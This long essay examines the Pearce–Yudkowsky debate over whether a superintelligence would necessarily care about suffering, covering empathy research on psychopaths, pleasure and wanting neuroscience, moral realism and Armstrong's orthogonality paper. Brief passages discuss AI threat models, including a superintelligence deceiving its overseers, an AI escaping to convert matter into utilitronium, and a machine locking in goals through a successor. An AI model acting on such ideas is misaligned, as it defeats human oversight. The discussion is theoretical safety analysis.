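Harma Meffert and colleagues at the University of Groningen (2013) scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 control participants. Both groups watched video clips of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers also touched the participants' own hands in similar ways, to find which brain areas respond when people are touched or hurt themselves. When participants simply watched the clips, these areas were less active in the offenders than in the control group. When the researchers told everyone to try to feel with the people in the clips, the difference became much smaller.

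Jean Decety and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners, of whom 37 scored at least 30 out of 40 on a standard checklist for psychopathy. The men looked at pictures of painful injuries and imagined them happening to themselves or to somebody else. When the high scorers imagined their own pain, the brain areas usually involved in pain responded normally, but when they imagined someone else's, the pattern was abnormal. The stronger a man's emotional and interpersonal psychopathic traits, the weaker the response in his amygdala and insula, two areas involved in emotion. Among the high scorers, these traits also went with more activity in the ventral striatum, an area linked to reward. This may be because some of them enjoyed the thought of other people's pain, but the area responds to other things too.

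Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers (2018) tested whether psychopaths take other people's perspectives automatically. They showed 106 male prisoners pictures of a figure in a room with dots on the walls, and asked how many dots the prisoner or the figure could see. People are usually slower to report how many dots they see when the figure sees a different number, because they keep track of its view without meaning to. Prisoners with more psychopathic traits showed less of this interference. They could still work out what the figure saw when asked.

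These results suggest that many psychopaths can take another person's point of view, and perhaps share some of the feeling, but tend not to do so unprompted. Pearce can point out that, as he said, psychopaths normally represent others' pain less fully than non-psychopaths do. But if they can share others' feelings when asked, having the capacity isn't enough to make someone kind. A superintelligence might also have the capacity and use it only when it helped with a plan. The evidence is limited, because a brain scan doesn't show exactly what someone feels, and watching a clip of a slapped hand is very different from sharing agony. None of these experiments tested Pearce's central claim that nobody could wantonly hurt a person while fully sharing that person's pain.

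### Cow Satan and the suffering subroutine

Kyre proposed "Cow Satan", a being that had experienced slaughter in simulation and still didn't care, to test that claim. Pearce gave two reasons for thinking such a being was impossible. He thought mirror-touch synaesthetes wouldn't wantonly harm each other, and he thought the idea of Cow Satan contained a hidden logical contradiction.

The claim about synaesthetes describes how humans behave, so it can't show that an exception is impossible. A contradiction would show this, but Pearce didn't say what the contradiction was. Having felt terror doesn't contradict causing it. People who have been bullied sometimes become bullies, and they know from experience what they are inflicting. Pearce could say that a memory of terror is too faint and that Cow Satan would have to feel the terror at the moment of slaughter. Then it would certainly want the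 terror to stop, but it could end it by switching off the simulation and still kill the cow.

But being able to describe Cow Satan doesn't prove that it could exist. One commenter in the thread made a similar point about an invisible unicorn, which is easy to picture until you ask about its properties and find that your mind is making them up as you go along. The case that Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer could exist is stronger, because he described how its parts would work. Kyre described only what Cow Satan knows and does, and conceded that it might not be able to exist in our universe.

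The commenter Kawoomba argued that a paperclip maximizer, "Clippy", would itself be in pain if it modeled a person in pain almost perfectly. In a mock trial before a "Reasoning Inquisition", Kawoomba reasoned that some part of Clippy's program would have to work just as that person's mind does. Yudkowsky doesn't believe in zombies, beings that are exactly like people but feel nothing. On that view, Kawoomba argued, if the person feels pain, the part of Clippy that models the person must feel it too. Kawoomba added that we say a human being is in pain even though only part of the brain produces the pain, so we should say the same of Clippy.

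Yudkowsky replied that predicting a process accurately doesn't always require copying it. For example, a Goodstein sequence is a series of whole numbers that can grow enormously but always ends at zero. A program that works through the whole sequence would eventually report zero, but only after far more steps than any computer could perform. A program that prints "0" gives the same answer without computing the sequence. Similarly, Clippy might use a shortcut to predict a scream without producing anything like the mental process behind it.

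Yudkowsky thought it quite likely that some of the models used by Clippy, the hypothetical paperclip maximizer, would be sentient. The designers of a Friendly AI would want it to avoid creating suffering people inside its predictions, but a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to avoid this. Another reader argued that the suffering would not change Clippy's behavior unless the subroutine that suffered had special access to Clippy's planning or outputs. The reader compared Clippy to a thrown rock with "suffering is wrong" painted on it, which would not swerve to avoid someone's head.

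Pearce doubted that digital computers could be conscious at all, and he required a superintelligence to have one unified experience. He could answer the example by saying that pain in a sealed-off subroutine no more belongs to Clippy than a patient's pain belongs to the hospital. That seems right, and if so, Kawoomba was wrong to say that Clippy as a whole would be suffering. But the hospital still has the patient's reports. If the subroutine can report everything useful about its pain to the planner, the planner can have all the information it needs without the pain itself affecting the plan. Pearce could still deny that the planner understood the pain, but not that some part of the machine had experienced it.

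### Feelings for paperclips

When Pearce wrote that anyone not profoundly disturbed by torture hadn't understood it, a reader replied that anyone who doesn't want to maximize paperclips hasn't understood "the ineffable appeal of paperclipping". Yudkowsky made the same comparison in his long comment. If a conscious creature had an overwhelming feeling that paperclips are wonderful, and fully knowing a feeling meant being moved by it, nobody could fully know that creature's feeling without starting to make paperclips. Pearce's argument would prove too much, because it would imply that every sufficiently well-informed mind would want to maximize paperclips as well as prevent suffering.

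The example concerns Pearce's principle about knowledge and motivation, which has to hold for any feeling a mind could have. Some readers missed this and objected that the standard paperclip maximizer has no feelings about paperclips, which is true but doesn't affect the example.

shminux asked what people should do if they discovered an ultimate bliss that only making paperclips could give. Pearce answered that the chemistry of bliss has no special connection with paperclips, so people could have the bliss without them. This is probably true of human brains. It doesn't deal with a creature whose feeling for paperclips isn't a kind of pleasure at all, which was the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

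Pearce called this imagined quality "clippiness" and agreed that, if it existed, people would be partly ignorant until they had experienced it. They could add a module for it to their brains, as they might add one for echolocation to learn what it is like to be a bat. Their minds would then contain both sublime bliss and pure clippiness, and each would seem valuable in itself. Pearce asked how such a mind could choose between them, and admitted that he was "floundering".

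If a mind can fully know both pain and clippiness, and the two motivate opposite actions, then full knowledge doesn't determine what it will do. It might act on the stronger feeling, or its designers might have decided in advance which one it would follow. Pearce responded by doubting that clippiness could exist. His best guess was that nature has only one scale of felt value, from agony to bliss. His argument from understanding needs this further claim to work.

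### Whether knowing includes feeling, and feeling includes wanting

The commenter RobbBB, who thought Pearce might be partly right, split the disagreement into two questions. The first is whether feelings are inherently motivating, or whether someone could be in anguish without wanting it to stop, or want it to stop without being at all inclined to act. The second is whether a mind must have a feeling to know everything about it. A mind might be able to capture every fact about a cow without experiencing anything the cow experiences, or to represent one kind of experience using another. RobbBB considered these questions for the philosophy of mind and computer science, and thought people could discuss them without first agreeing about morality.

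Pearce's argument requires that pain always include an urge to end it, because otherwise a mind could feel a cow's pain and remain indifferent. It also requires that fully understanding pain involve feeling it. Otherwise a mind could know everything about pain without feeling any, and the urge might never arise.

On whether feelings include motives, RobbBB mentioned a case from a 1980 paper by the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined a madman whose pain feels just like ours but has none of the usual effects. It makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. Some philosophers think such a state wouldn't really be pain, which would support Pearce. Real patients with pain asymbolia, a condition that usually follows damage to the insula, recognize pain and can locate it, but it doesn't seem to bother them, and some smile during painful tests. Pearce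 could plausibly reply that they feel the sensation of pain without its awfulness, and that his argument was always about the awfulness. This reply makes the link between feeling and motive tighter, but it also means that some of what people ordinarily call pain doesn't motivate them.

Pearce's own remarks about pleasure make his position harder to defend. When Yudkowsky described the attraction of happiness as a motivation in disguise, Pearce objected that heroin is said to produce pure bliss without desire, and that scientists can separate enjoyment from wanting by acting on different brain systems. If that is right, a mind could know bliss firsthand without being moved to pursue it. Pearce might say that pain works differently, but he would have to explain why.

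Neither side had much more than intuition about whether a mind must feel pain to know everything about it. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who could break a feeling into parts and model them would know everything about it. Pearce thought that a complete list of physical facts could leave you "none the wiser" about what it is like to be a bat. Nobody has a theory of consciousness good enough to decide between them.

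Even if the answer to both questions is yes, a superintelligence might not be benevolent. RobbBB noted that someone who modelled a cow by feeling what it felt might be motivated only "in some tiny powerless portion of oneself". Pearce's argument also requires the feeling to reach whatever part of the mind makes the decisions, and to outweigh all its other goals.

### Whether Pearce's argument is true by definition

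Pearce's statement about torture has the same problem as his definition of a full representation of pain. If any mind that is undisturbed by pain counts as not having understood it, no discovery could be evidence against his view.

Arbital compares redefining "intelligent" or "understands" to exclude a paperclip maximizer with the "No True Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge, hears about one who does, and replies that no *true* Scotsman would. The article addresses people who think that knowing what is right must motivate every mind that knows it. Faced with a working paperclip maximizer, they could deny that it is intelligent, even while it builds shells around stars to collect their energy, or that it truly understands human values, even though it predicts with extreme accuracy what people will say about them. Neither denial would make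 the machine any weaker. They could also claim that its lack of understanding would make it worse at achieving things, which would matter a great deal if true.

Pearce told Sarokrae that he wasn't trying to win "some empty definitional victory", and his substantive claim is easier to assess without the word "understand". He holds that a mind would refuse to cause agony for trivial reasons if it felt that agony as vividly as the victim, in the same unified experience that guided its actions. He gave up the broader claim that any mind able to predict suffering perfectly would care about it when he accepted that an unconscious optimizer was possible. The remaining claim is about how minds work, and it could be false. It has modest support from the finding that people with mirror pain gave up more money to spare a stranger pain.

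But this claim is not enough to answer the institute, which worried about any machine powerful enough to be dangerous. Pearce would have to show that every such machine would come to feel what its victims felt, and he didn't believe this himself. In his reply about Cow Satan, he wrote that "narrow" superintelligences might convert cows and humans into paperclips without any insight into what they were doing.

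The institute didn't need to deny that some minds might become kinder as they learned. Arbital describes the orthogonality thesis as a claim about the whole range of possible designs, not a claim that every design can have every goal. If Pearce is right about minds that feel, engineers might be unable to make a mind with a wide enough capacity for empathy indifferent to suffering. They could still build Clippy if they gave it no empathetic feelings or kept those feelings from affecting its decisions.

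## Whether pleasure and pain carry value that any mind would recognize

Pearce's guess that nature has only one scale of felt value was part of his larger claim that the pleasure-pain axis "discloses the world's inbuilt metric of (dis)value". He thought that nobody could find anything good or bad without this axis. On this view, the badness of agony is a fact about the world that creatures discover by being in agony.

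The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that for any natural property, such as being pleasant, you can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. Pearce thought this question was not open for unbearable agony, because nobody experiencing it wonders whether it is bad for them. He thought the same was true of panic in a fish, a cow or a human being.

Yudkowsky could accept this, because it concerns what is bad for the sufferer. Pearce must also show that what is bad for the cow is bad in a sense that a mind quite unlike a cow would recognize.

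### The paperclip fetishist

Pearce argued that pleasure and pain give everything else its value, using the example of the man whom experimenters had trained to adore paperclips. In vertebrates, nerve fibres run from the limbic system, which Pearce treats as the seat of pleasure and pain, to the neocortex, which handles perception and thought, so the sight or idea of a thing can feel good or bad. Paperclips seem precious in themselves to the man, but the feeling comes from his limbic system.

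If a surgeon cut those connections, or a doctor gave the man drugs to block both dopamine and the mu-opioid receptors on which morphine acts, he would still recognize a paperclip but would no longer be attracted to it. Pearce added that a fetishist clever enough to convert the world into paperclips would have to learn this neuroscience, and so would see through his own obsession.

Pearce argued that the badness of agony, unlike the appeal of paperclips, doesn't depend on an outside object. Blocking the signals that make paperclips attractive leaves ordinary bits of wire, whereas blocking the signals that produce agony removes the agony itself, so nothing is left for anyone to find neutral.

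That is a real difference, but the fetishist's cure comes from the drugs, not from what he learns. A mother who reads that hormones helped attach her to her baby doesn't stop loving the baby. The fetishist might likewise learn where his passion came from, keep it, and avoid surgery. The example also covers only minds whose wants depend on pleasure, and Yudkowsky had designed his paperclip maximizer to work without pleasure.

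### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

Yudkowsky thought he knew why Pearce found the idea of inbuilt value convincing, because he had once believed it himself. He had read Pearce's websites at sixteen and called himself a former "Pearcean". By his account, he rejected the view in 2003, when he worked out why happiness seems compelling.

He had described this pull as an instruction in the brain's code that the mind mistakes for a property of the thing it wants. A rotting carcass, for example, seems disgusting in itself, but a vulture finds it appetizing. Most people can accept that the disgust is in them and not in the meat. The same mistake is much harder to notice with happiness, since everyone we know finds it attractive and there is no outside object to compare it with. If Yudkowsky is right, the contrast between agony and paperclips shows only that we can notice ourselves making the mistake about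 paperclips.

Yudkowsky thought Pearce was mistaking a quirk of his own mind for a feature of all minds. Pearce replied, "Maybe so!" but very much doubted that he was special. He probably isn't special among animals, which all inherited their nervous systems from common ancestors, but that is weak evidence about minds built from scratch.

Yudkowsky also argued that Pearce's view works only if happiness remains unexplained. Once someone can explain the appeal of happiness in terms of parts that feel nothing, he argued, they can build a mind that models those parts without being moved by them. He therefore called the view "supernatural", though he accepted that it wouldn't seem so to Pearce. One commenter replied that we are more certain of consciousness than of anything else, so if it can't be reduced to nonmental facts, those facts must leave something out.

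Pearce could have given a similar answer. In the comments on *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, a 2013 LessWrong post by Jonatas Müller, he defended the philosopher Galen Strawson's view that experience is the intrinsic nature of the physical world, which physics describes only mathematically. If Strawson is right, experience is physical but not made of anything nonmental. That would rule out Yudkowsky's reduction, but it wouldn't make the badness of a cow's pain compelling to a machine that doesn't feel the pain.

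Yudkowsky accused Pearce of basing definite claims on his own confusion. The complaint is fair, but Yudkowsky claimed to "fully and exactly understand" that confusion even though nobody had yet explained happiness in the way Yudkowsky's argument requires.

### Objective importance without universal appeal

Yudkowsky held that the value of happiness is not a matter of opinion, even if some minds can be indifferent to it. He called himself a moral cognitivist, meaning that he thinks moral statements are true or false. In his account, a word like "better" refers to a fixed logical function that maps the facts of a situation to a moral judgment. Whether it is wrong to torture a cat depends on that function and on the physical fact that cats suffer. A paperclip maximizer could work out the same judgment, but it chooses its actions by a different function.

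One reader of the thread alluded to aliens from a Yudkowsky story who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the right size, which must be a prime number. A heap of 91 is incorrect because 91 is 7 × 13. Anyone can check this, and it would stay true if all the aliens changed their minds, but no human feels any need to scatter the heap. Yudkowsky thinks a paperclip maximizer would regard human morality in much the same way.

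This let him avoid error theory, the view that moral statements are never true because they all refer to something that doesn't exist. He thought nothing could compel every possible mind. If being good required that, nothing would be good, and he would have to be indifferent between a universe of happiness and one of paperclips. He concluded that being good had never required it, so he could still call happiness objectively important.

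Another commenter compared this to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's account of the word "water". Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup. When we say "water" we mean H₂O, and the planet's inhabitants mean their own liquid, so neither is wrong. The comparison also shows a difficulty for Yudkowsky. If two people's moral words refer to slightly different standards, they aren't really disagreeing when they argue about what is good, and that might be true of Pearce and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's view requires people to share roughly one standard, and whether they do is an empirical question.

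#### Which kind of realism?

Yudkowsky said that Pearce was a moral realist and that he himself was not. The commenter RobbBB pointed out that by the usual definition Yudkowsky was a realist too, because he thought some moral statements were true. RobbBB then listed stronger claims that Yudkowsky might be denying. The table puts these in plainer words, with Yudkowsky's own definition in the last row. Some entries are inferences from what each man wrote, because they didn't state every position outright.

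| Claim | Yudkowsky | Pearce |
|---|---|---|
| Some moral statements are true | Yes | Yes |
| Their truth depends partly on facts about the world, not just on definitions | Yes | Yes |
| Believing a moral statement isn't enough to make it true | Yes | Yes |
| Some moral facts don't depend on anyone's experience | Not discussed | No |
| One moral standard is correct, and not only by its own lights | No | Probably |
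| Moral facts are separate from the world that physics describes | No | No sign of it |
| Some facts would move any mind that knew them | No | Yes, according to Yudkowsky |

RobbBB thought Pearce's view was close to the belief in a single correct standard. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because he objected to the idea of facts that motivate every mind. He wanted a name for this idea that described how it feels to believe it, and thought "moral realism" would work. RobbBB suggested "naïve realism" or "magical absolutism" instead, partly because readers who didn't distinguish cognitivism from realism might mistakenly reject Yudkowsky's own view if he called the idea "moral realism".

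Pearce said that his case against Jane didn't depend on realism, and that an anti-realist could also accept his point about understanding a bat. He was right about the bat, because what echolocation is like is not a moral question. But an anti-realist can't accept his claim that there is an inbuilt metric of value, because that means the world itself makes some things better than others. RobbBB thought Pearce still had to explain why anyone who didn't already accept his standard of rationality should adopt it.

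### Bliss without desire

Pearce's remark about heroin tested Yudkowsky's diagnosis, because if happiness were only a form of motivation, a mind with no motivation couldn't be blissful. He also suggested a cleaner test, disabling the dopamine system and delivering opioids directly to two "hedonic hotspots", small areas deep in the brain that amplify pleasure, one in the nucleus accumbens and one in the ventral pallidum. He said doing the reverse would produce desire without pleasure.

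Yudkowsky was unsure how to reply and offered two answers. First, he suggested that an experience doesn't count as positive reinforcement unless it leaves you with some preference for repeating it. Heroin may remove desire while the high lasts, but the thought of the bliss makes people want it again. Second, he suggested that a "superBuddhist" who can no longer want or choose anything, even which thought to think next, couldn't be happy either. He thought we imagine otherwise because we picture the superBuddhist's state from inside a mind that still has desires.

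Much of the relevant research comes from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues at the University of Michigan. In *Positive Affect*, Nguyen, Naffziger and Berridge (2021) define "liking" as the pleasurable impact of a reward, and "wanting" as a process that makes rewards and their cues attractive. They put both words in quotation marks because both processes can occur without conscious feeling. Researchers measure "liking" in rats by their facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

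In the 1980s most researchers, including Berridge, thought dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed his mind. Researchers destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats never again ate, drank or went after any other reward of their own accord, but when sugar solution ran into their mouths they licked their lips as much as normal rats. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased the licking further. This is very close to the experiment Pearce had in mind. In people, too, suppressing dopamine reduces how much they want rewards but not how much they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as anyone else.

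Wanting can also occur without liking. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons delivered nothing and that they were trying each equally, but they kept pressing the one for cocaine. In an experiment reviewed in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (Castro, Cole and Berridge, 2015), electrical stimulation made rats eat over four times as much without making them show more liking for sugar.

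The opioid half of Pearce's recipe is less clear-cut, because opioids seem to affect wanting as well as pleasure. Castro and colleagues report that injecting an opioid drug into the pallidum hotspot made rats like sugar more but also eat more, and the same happens with the accumbens hotspot. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, found another hotspot and noted that all of them lie inside the larger network that produces wanting. Their rats licked more when they tasted sugar but didn't lick beforehand, so the drugs seem to have amplified a pleasure rather than created one. In people, *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* found that a drug that blocks opioid receptors reduced how much volunteers said they wanted everyday items such as candles and batteries.

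Heroin is a disputed case. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, discuss scans of long-term users in whom 50 mg of heroin produced a euphoric high but no measurable release of dopamine. This would support Pearce's view, but the users were on methadone, a long-acting opioid, and had last taken it only a day before. The scanning method is also insensitive, since a fivefold rise in dopamine changes the signal by only about 10%. Another group found a change of 8 to 9% after giving morphine to people who had used opioids but weren't dependent on them.

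#### What this means for the two answers

The evidence partly supports Yudkowsky's first answer. Robinson and Berridge cite many studies in which sights and places associated with opioids trigger craving in users. This can happen long after they stop using. But they theorize that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system oversensitive, and that the resulting craving can grow while the pleasure stays the same or declines. So people may want heroin again for reasons that have little to do with remembering bliss. And if the rats without dopamine enjoyed their sugar, they did so without wanting more later.

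The superBuddhist is harder to rule out, because a rat's face doesn't prove that the rat feels anything. Castro and colleagues note that rats still make these faces after surgeons disconnect the forebrain from the brainstem, although the faces no longer change with hunger. Parkinson's patients can say they enjoy a milkshake, but none has lost all desire. No experiment has examined a person with no motivation at all who reports being happy.

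On balance the evidence favours Pearce on the narrow question, since liking and wanting are separate processes. But the same evidence also strengthens the objection that a superintelligence might experience bliss and still do nothing to bring it about.

A rat experiment raises the same difficulty for pain. In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) used laser light to activate cells in the central amygdala, a part of the brain involved in motivation, whenever a rat came within two centimetres of an electrified rod. Ordinary rats touched the rod a few times and then kept away, averaging fewer than two shocks a session over three days. Rats with the laser averaged about 14, and they climbed over a barrier the size of a shoebox to reach the rod. On the fourth day the researchers left the laser off, and one group's contacts fell to less than 15% of their earlier level. When they turned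 it back on the next day, most of the attraction returned.

These rats were much like Pearce's paperclip fetishist. A signal from elsewhere in the brain made an object irresistible, and without the signal the object lost nearly all its appeal. But the appeal doesn't seem to have come from pleasure. About 40% of the rats wouldn't work for the laser by itself, yet those rats were nearly as drawn to the rod as the others. *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, an earlier paper on the same effect, reports that a similar rod that gave no shocks didn't become attractive. These findings suggest that an object can become attractive without involving Pearce's pleasure-pain axis.

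The experiment doesn't show that the shocks hurt as much as usual. On the first day, the laser-treated rats spent about 13 seconds trying to bury the rod, a normal defence, while ordinary rats spent over two minutes, so the laser may have dulled their fear or pain. How often wanting departs from reward value is also open to dispute. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, holds that wanting normally follows reward value and that the exceptions mostly involve artificial interference or illness. This is a good reason to expect pleasure to guide healthy animals, but a much weaker reason to expect it to guide a designed mind, in which every connection between feeling and action would be artificial.

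### Jonatas Müller's argument from certainty

Jonatas Müller, whose post drew Pearce into the comments, tried to reach a similar conclusion by asking what we can know for certain. He argued that you might be living in a simulation, in which case most of your beliefs about the outside world would be false, but you couldn't be wrong in the same way about whether you feel good or bad. A man who kisses a woman can't be sure that she is more than computer data, but he can be sure that the kiss felt good. Müller concluded that good and bad feelings are the only things we directly know to be valuable, and that everything else people value is either a means to good feelings or a mistake.

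His other premise was that personal identity is an illusion. If you are no more closely related to yourself tomorrow than to anyone else, there is no logical basis for favouring your own feelings. He thought a superintelligence would easily understand both points and would therefore give weight to the feelings of every creature. He allowed a small bias toward your own feelings. If you are 100% certain of your own experiences and only 95% certain that other people have any, you might give your own about 5% more weight.

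In reply, a commenter called Carl asked why certainty should matter so much, since people also directly feel anger, or approval when they imagine a more equal society. Jonatas Müller answered that anger is about something in the outside world, which might not be as it seems, whereas the badness of a bad feeling concerns only the feeling itself. The distinction is reasonable, but someone can be sure that a feeling is unpleasant without being sure that unpleasant feelings are the only things worth preventing.

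Carl was also unconvinced that people were mistaken to value things other than pleasure. Rewards shape many of our desires, so someone could say that a wish to be remembered after death is a misdirected desire for pleasure. But evolution shaped us too, and by the same reasoning any pleasure that doesn't help us have children would be a mistake.

Jonatas Müller challenged his critics to name a value that didn't reduce to good and bad feelings. One reader answered that he wanted to know more about the future, even though he expected little use or enjoyment from the knowledge and could have had more fun doing something else. Müller had already argued in the thread that wanting was irrelevant, because liking "can be empirically and directly verified to be good", while evolution and culture make people want things that are bad for them. That lets him discount the reader's wish, but an argument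 about what a superintelligence will do has to address wanting, because a mind acts on what it wants.

Another commenter asked which part of the program would fail if someone built a superintelligent robot to maximize paperclips. Jonatas Müller didn't identify one, but answered that a general superintelligence wouldn't choose such a goal because it would be "terribly stupid, philosophically". In his post, he also concedes that humans might manage to build a superintelligence that behaves unethically. He calls this perhaps the gravest existential risk we face, and the Singularity Institute was worried about it too.

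### Whether a superintelligence would discover moral truths

About ten years later, a moral realist in the effective altruism movement revived the argument without tying it so closely to feeling. The realist started with Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and argued that if he were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. The realist argued that a machine millions of times cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann would see just as clearly that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, and would change its goal. Still, the realist gave the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance of being true.

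The realist's best point compared moral facts with those of mathematics and logic. To take over the world, a machine would have to know calculus, and it would surely know that there are no married bachelors. A good enough reasoner discovers such facts even though they aren't about physical objects. If there are moral facts of a similar kind, it would be odd for the machine to miss only those. If it had never felt pleasure, it might find a way to feel it, just as people might try an unknown experience if enough aliens told them it was the best thing in the universe.

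A commenter gave the strongest reply by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality, roughly what people mean by intelligence, is weighing evidence properly and avoiding contradictions. Substantive rationality, which is closer to wisdom, is caring about the right things. Parfit's man is procedurally rational. He knows that pain on Tuesday will hurt as much as pain on Wednesday and that the calendar is a human convention. His preference may be crazy, but more information or better logic wouldn't remove it.

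The commenter argued that many different sets of beliefs are perfectly coherent, and that reasoning moves you towards one close to the beliefs you started with, with nothing to mark out the true set. The realist replied that reasoning can also grasp new truths directly, as people seem to do when they first see that it is absurd not to care about pain just because it will fall on a Tuesday. But a false belief in arithmetic eventually leads to a contradiction or a practical failure, such as a collapsed bridge, and a machine that makes paperclips could be wrong about morality without running into either. So even if moral realism is true, the comparison with mathematics doesn't show that intelligence alone would lead a machine to the moral facts.

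In the *Decision Theory FAQ* thread, whowhowho suggested that a machine might discover such values by accident. A paperclip maximizer can't tell in advance which discoveries will help it make paperclips, so it has to investigate everything, including what pain is like, and what it learns might change its goal. Another reader asked whether Gandhi would read the Necronomicon, a fictional book of magic, if doing so would give him power to help people but would probably turn him evil. whowhowho answered that a machine wouldn't know beforehand which book was the Necronomicon.

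That reply is fair, and goals that drift as a machine learns are a serious engineering problem. But two other comments limit how much the reply helps the realist. A machine that expected its goals to drift could first design a successor with fixed goals. And if its goals drifted anyway, there would be no particular reason for them to drift towards kindness.

Philosophers have also asked whether the standard argument about AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (this Müller is not Jonatas), argued that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, but that the orthogonality thesis is only about instrumental intelligence. If so, the two premises don't combine into a valid argument. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) defended the standard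 argument in reply. The objection succeeds only if a mind with enough general intelligence to escape would also revise its goals. Yudkowsky's example of the pill that would make him enjoy murder suggests why such a mind might refuse to revise them.

One of Jonatas Müller's critics argued that a much less intelligent person or program could use an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions, to pursue any goal. They could ask it how to achieve the goal and then follow the instructions. Yudkowsky made a similar point about connecting a system's factual answers to something that acts on them. A moral realist could reply that an oracle that had discovered moral truths would refuse to help with a cruel plan. But an oracle that refused would have aims of its own, and the realist would have to show that nobody could build one that simply answered.

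## Whether minds that control their own pleasure would all choose bliss

Pearce also made a weaker claim, which depends on neither moral facts nor perfect empathy. In the 2012 comments on the draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he suggested that creatures that had evolved with pleasure and pain might all end up feeling very well all their lives once they could edit their own genes and control their own reward systems. This is a prediction about behaviour, so evidence about motivation can count for or against it. Pearce said people could take it seriously without believing in objective value, because it relies only on the observation that creatures with feelings prefer bliss to agony.

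### The heroin comparison

Pearce began by asking how varied human motives are. He agreed that psychological hedonism, the theory that people ultimately do everything for the sake of pleasure, is too simple in its crude form. But he pointed out that one good reason not to try heroin is that everyone's opioid system works in much the same way. If a violinist and a banker with little in common both tried it, their goals could converge on getting the next dose.

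Pearce then imagined all the parts of the universe where living things learn to rewrite their own genes. If a more refined hedonism is true, these creatures might converge too, though not on heroin or wireheading (stimulating one's own reward centres directly). People tend to return to their usual level of well-being after good or bad news, which is known as the hedonic treadmill. Pearce thought that advanced creatures might raise this level and still lead active lives, with ups and downs all far better than ours.

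Pearce quoted the physicist Frank Wilczek, who had suggested in 2008 that a future mind might search for its best possible states and keep a library of these "magic moments" to relive. Discovery and triumph need novelty, so the mind would have to suppress its memory of earlier visits. As energy became scarce, it could keep cycling through the same moments on reversible computers, which use no energy but can't store new memories. Wilczek's mind is a poor model for Pearce's proposal because it can no longer learn. Wilczek also assumed that the mind's goal would be to reach certain internal states, whereas a paperclip maximizer's goal is to make paperclips.

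Heroin shows that a shared reward system can overpower very different ambitions, but it is weaker evidence about what people would choose if they were in control. On Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated use makes users want the drug more even if they enjoy it no more than before. Addicts may therefore end up wanting the same thing because they have lost the control over their desires that Pearce's creatures would have gained. Pearce also offered the similarity of people's opioid systems as a reason not to try heroin. A violinist who expects the drug to replace her love of music has a reason to refuse it while she still loves music, and an advanced mind might refuse permanent bliss for the same reason.

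Pearce did not think convergence was inevitable. He named selection pressure as one reason advanced creatures wouldn't all become wireheads, presumably because a creature that did nothing but enjoy itself would leave fewer descendants than its rivals. He also accepted that orthogonality was plausible for a machine if the institute was right about the intelligence explosion. For example, a well-meaning classical utilitarian might build an AI that escaped and began turning everything within reach into utilitronium.

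A reader objected that obstacles like these might stop minds from reaching bliss without showing that those minds wanted anything else. The objection is fair if the thesis is about what minds would choose, but it doesn't help predict what will happen. Pearce concluded only that nobody yet knew enough to rule convergence out.

### What Armstrong's paper rules out

*General purpose intelligence* distinguishes two ways orthogonality could be false. The weaker, which Armstrong calls incompleteness, is that no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories. The stronger, convergence, is that every such superintelligence would have one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range people already have.

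According to *General purpose intelligence*, anyone who denies orthogonality must believe that for some goal G, no efficient algorithm that pursues G could exist in the real world. Armstrong spelled out what this implies. A designer with unlimited intelligence and time would fail to build such an algorithm, as would a human society that badly wanted one and had a million years, huge resources and a thorough knowledge of AI. Neither evolution nor any kind of training could produce it.

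Armstrong argued that it would also follow that nobody could build a question-answering oracle, because a human-level AI with goal G could use the oracle's answers to choose actions. A superintelligence would always be able to deceive a committee of overseers, however careful they were. Every other method of controlling one would also have to fail. One method Armstrong described was to offer a kind AI a large reward for working towards G for a day, switch it off before giving it the reward, and start a fresh copy the next morning.

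Pearce's claim about evolved minds is compatible with orthogonality on all these points. He said only that creatures with similar reward systems might come to want similar things, not that other goals were impossible. A society might have the ability to build a paperclip maximizer for a million years and never want to. One reader of the draft made the related point that human societies would accept very few goals as long-term aims. The reader also suggested that agents with almost any goal might be possible but unstable, so that even a slight drift in their values would carry them towards the "right" ones. Dangerous machines would then come only from deliberate attempts to build them. Armstrong replied that he could deal with such arguments once the foundations were strong.

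Armstrong also pointed to the variety of human beings, who include saints, serial killers and people who enjoy watching torture. He thought people could build an AI with any goal that a human has ever had. A reader answered that many people with strong sexual fetishes would be happy without them, and that some killers hate their compulsion. This didn't hurt Armstrong's case, which required only that such goals exist. It does give Pearce some support, because people who could edit their desires would probably remove the ones they hated, making human motives less varied. But they would keep the desires they approved of, which might still differ a good deal and need not include a desire for bliss.

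Another reader had complained that Armstrong picked too strong an opponent, and suggested that he consider "partial convergence" instead. About ten years later, a critic in the effective altruism movement developed this complaint into a long essay. The critic separated three claims that people make under the name of orthogonality:

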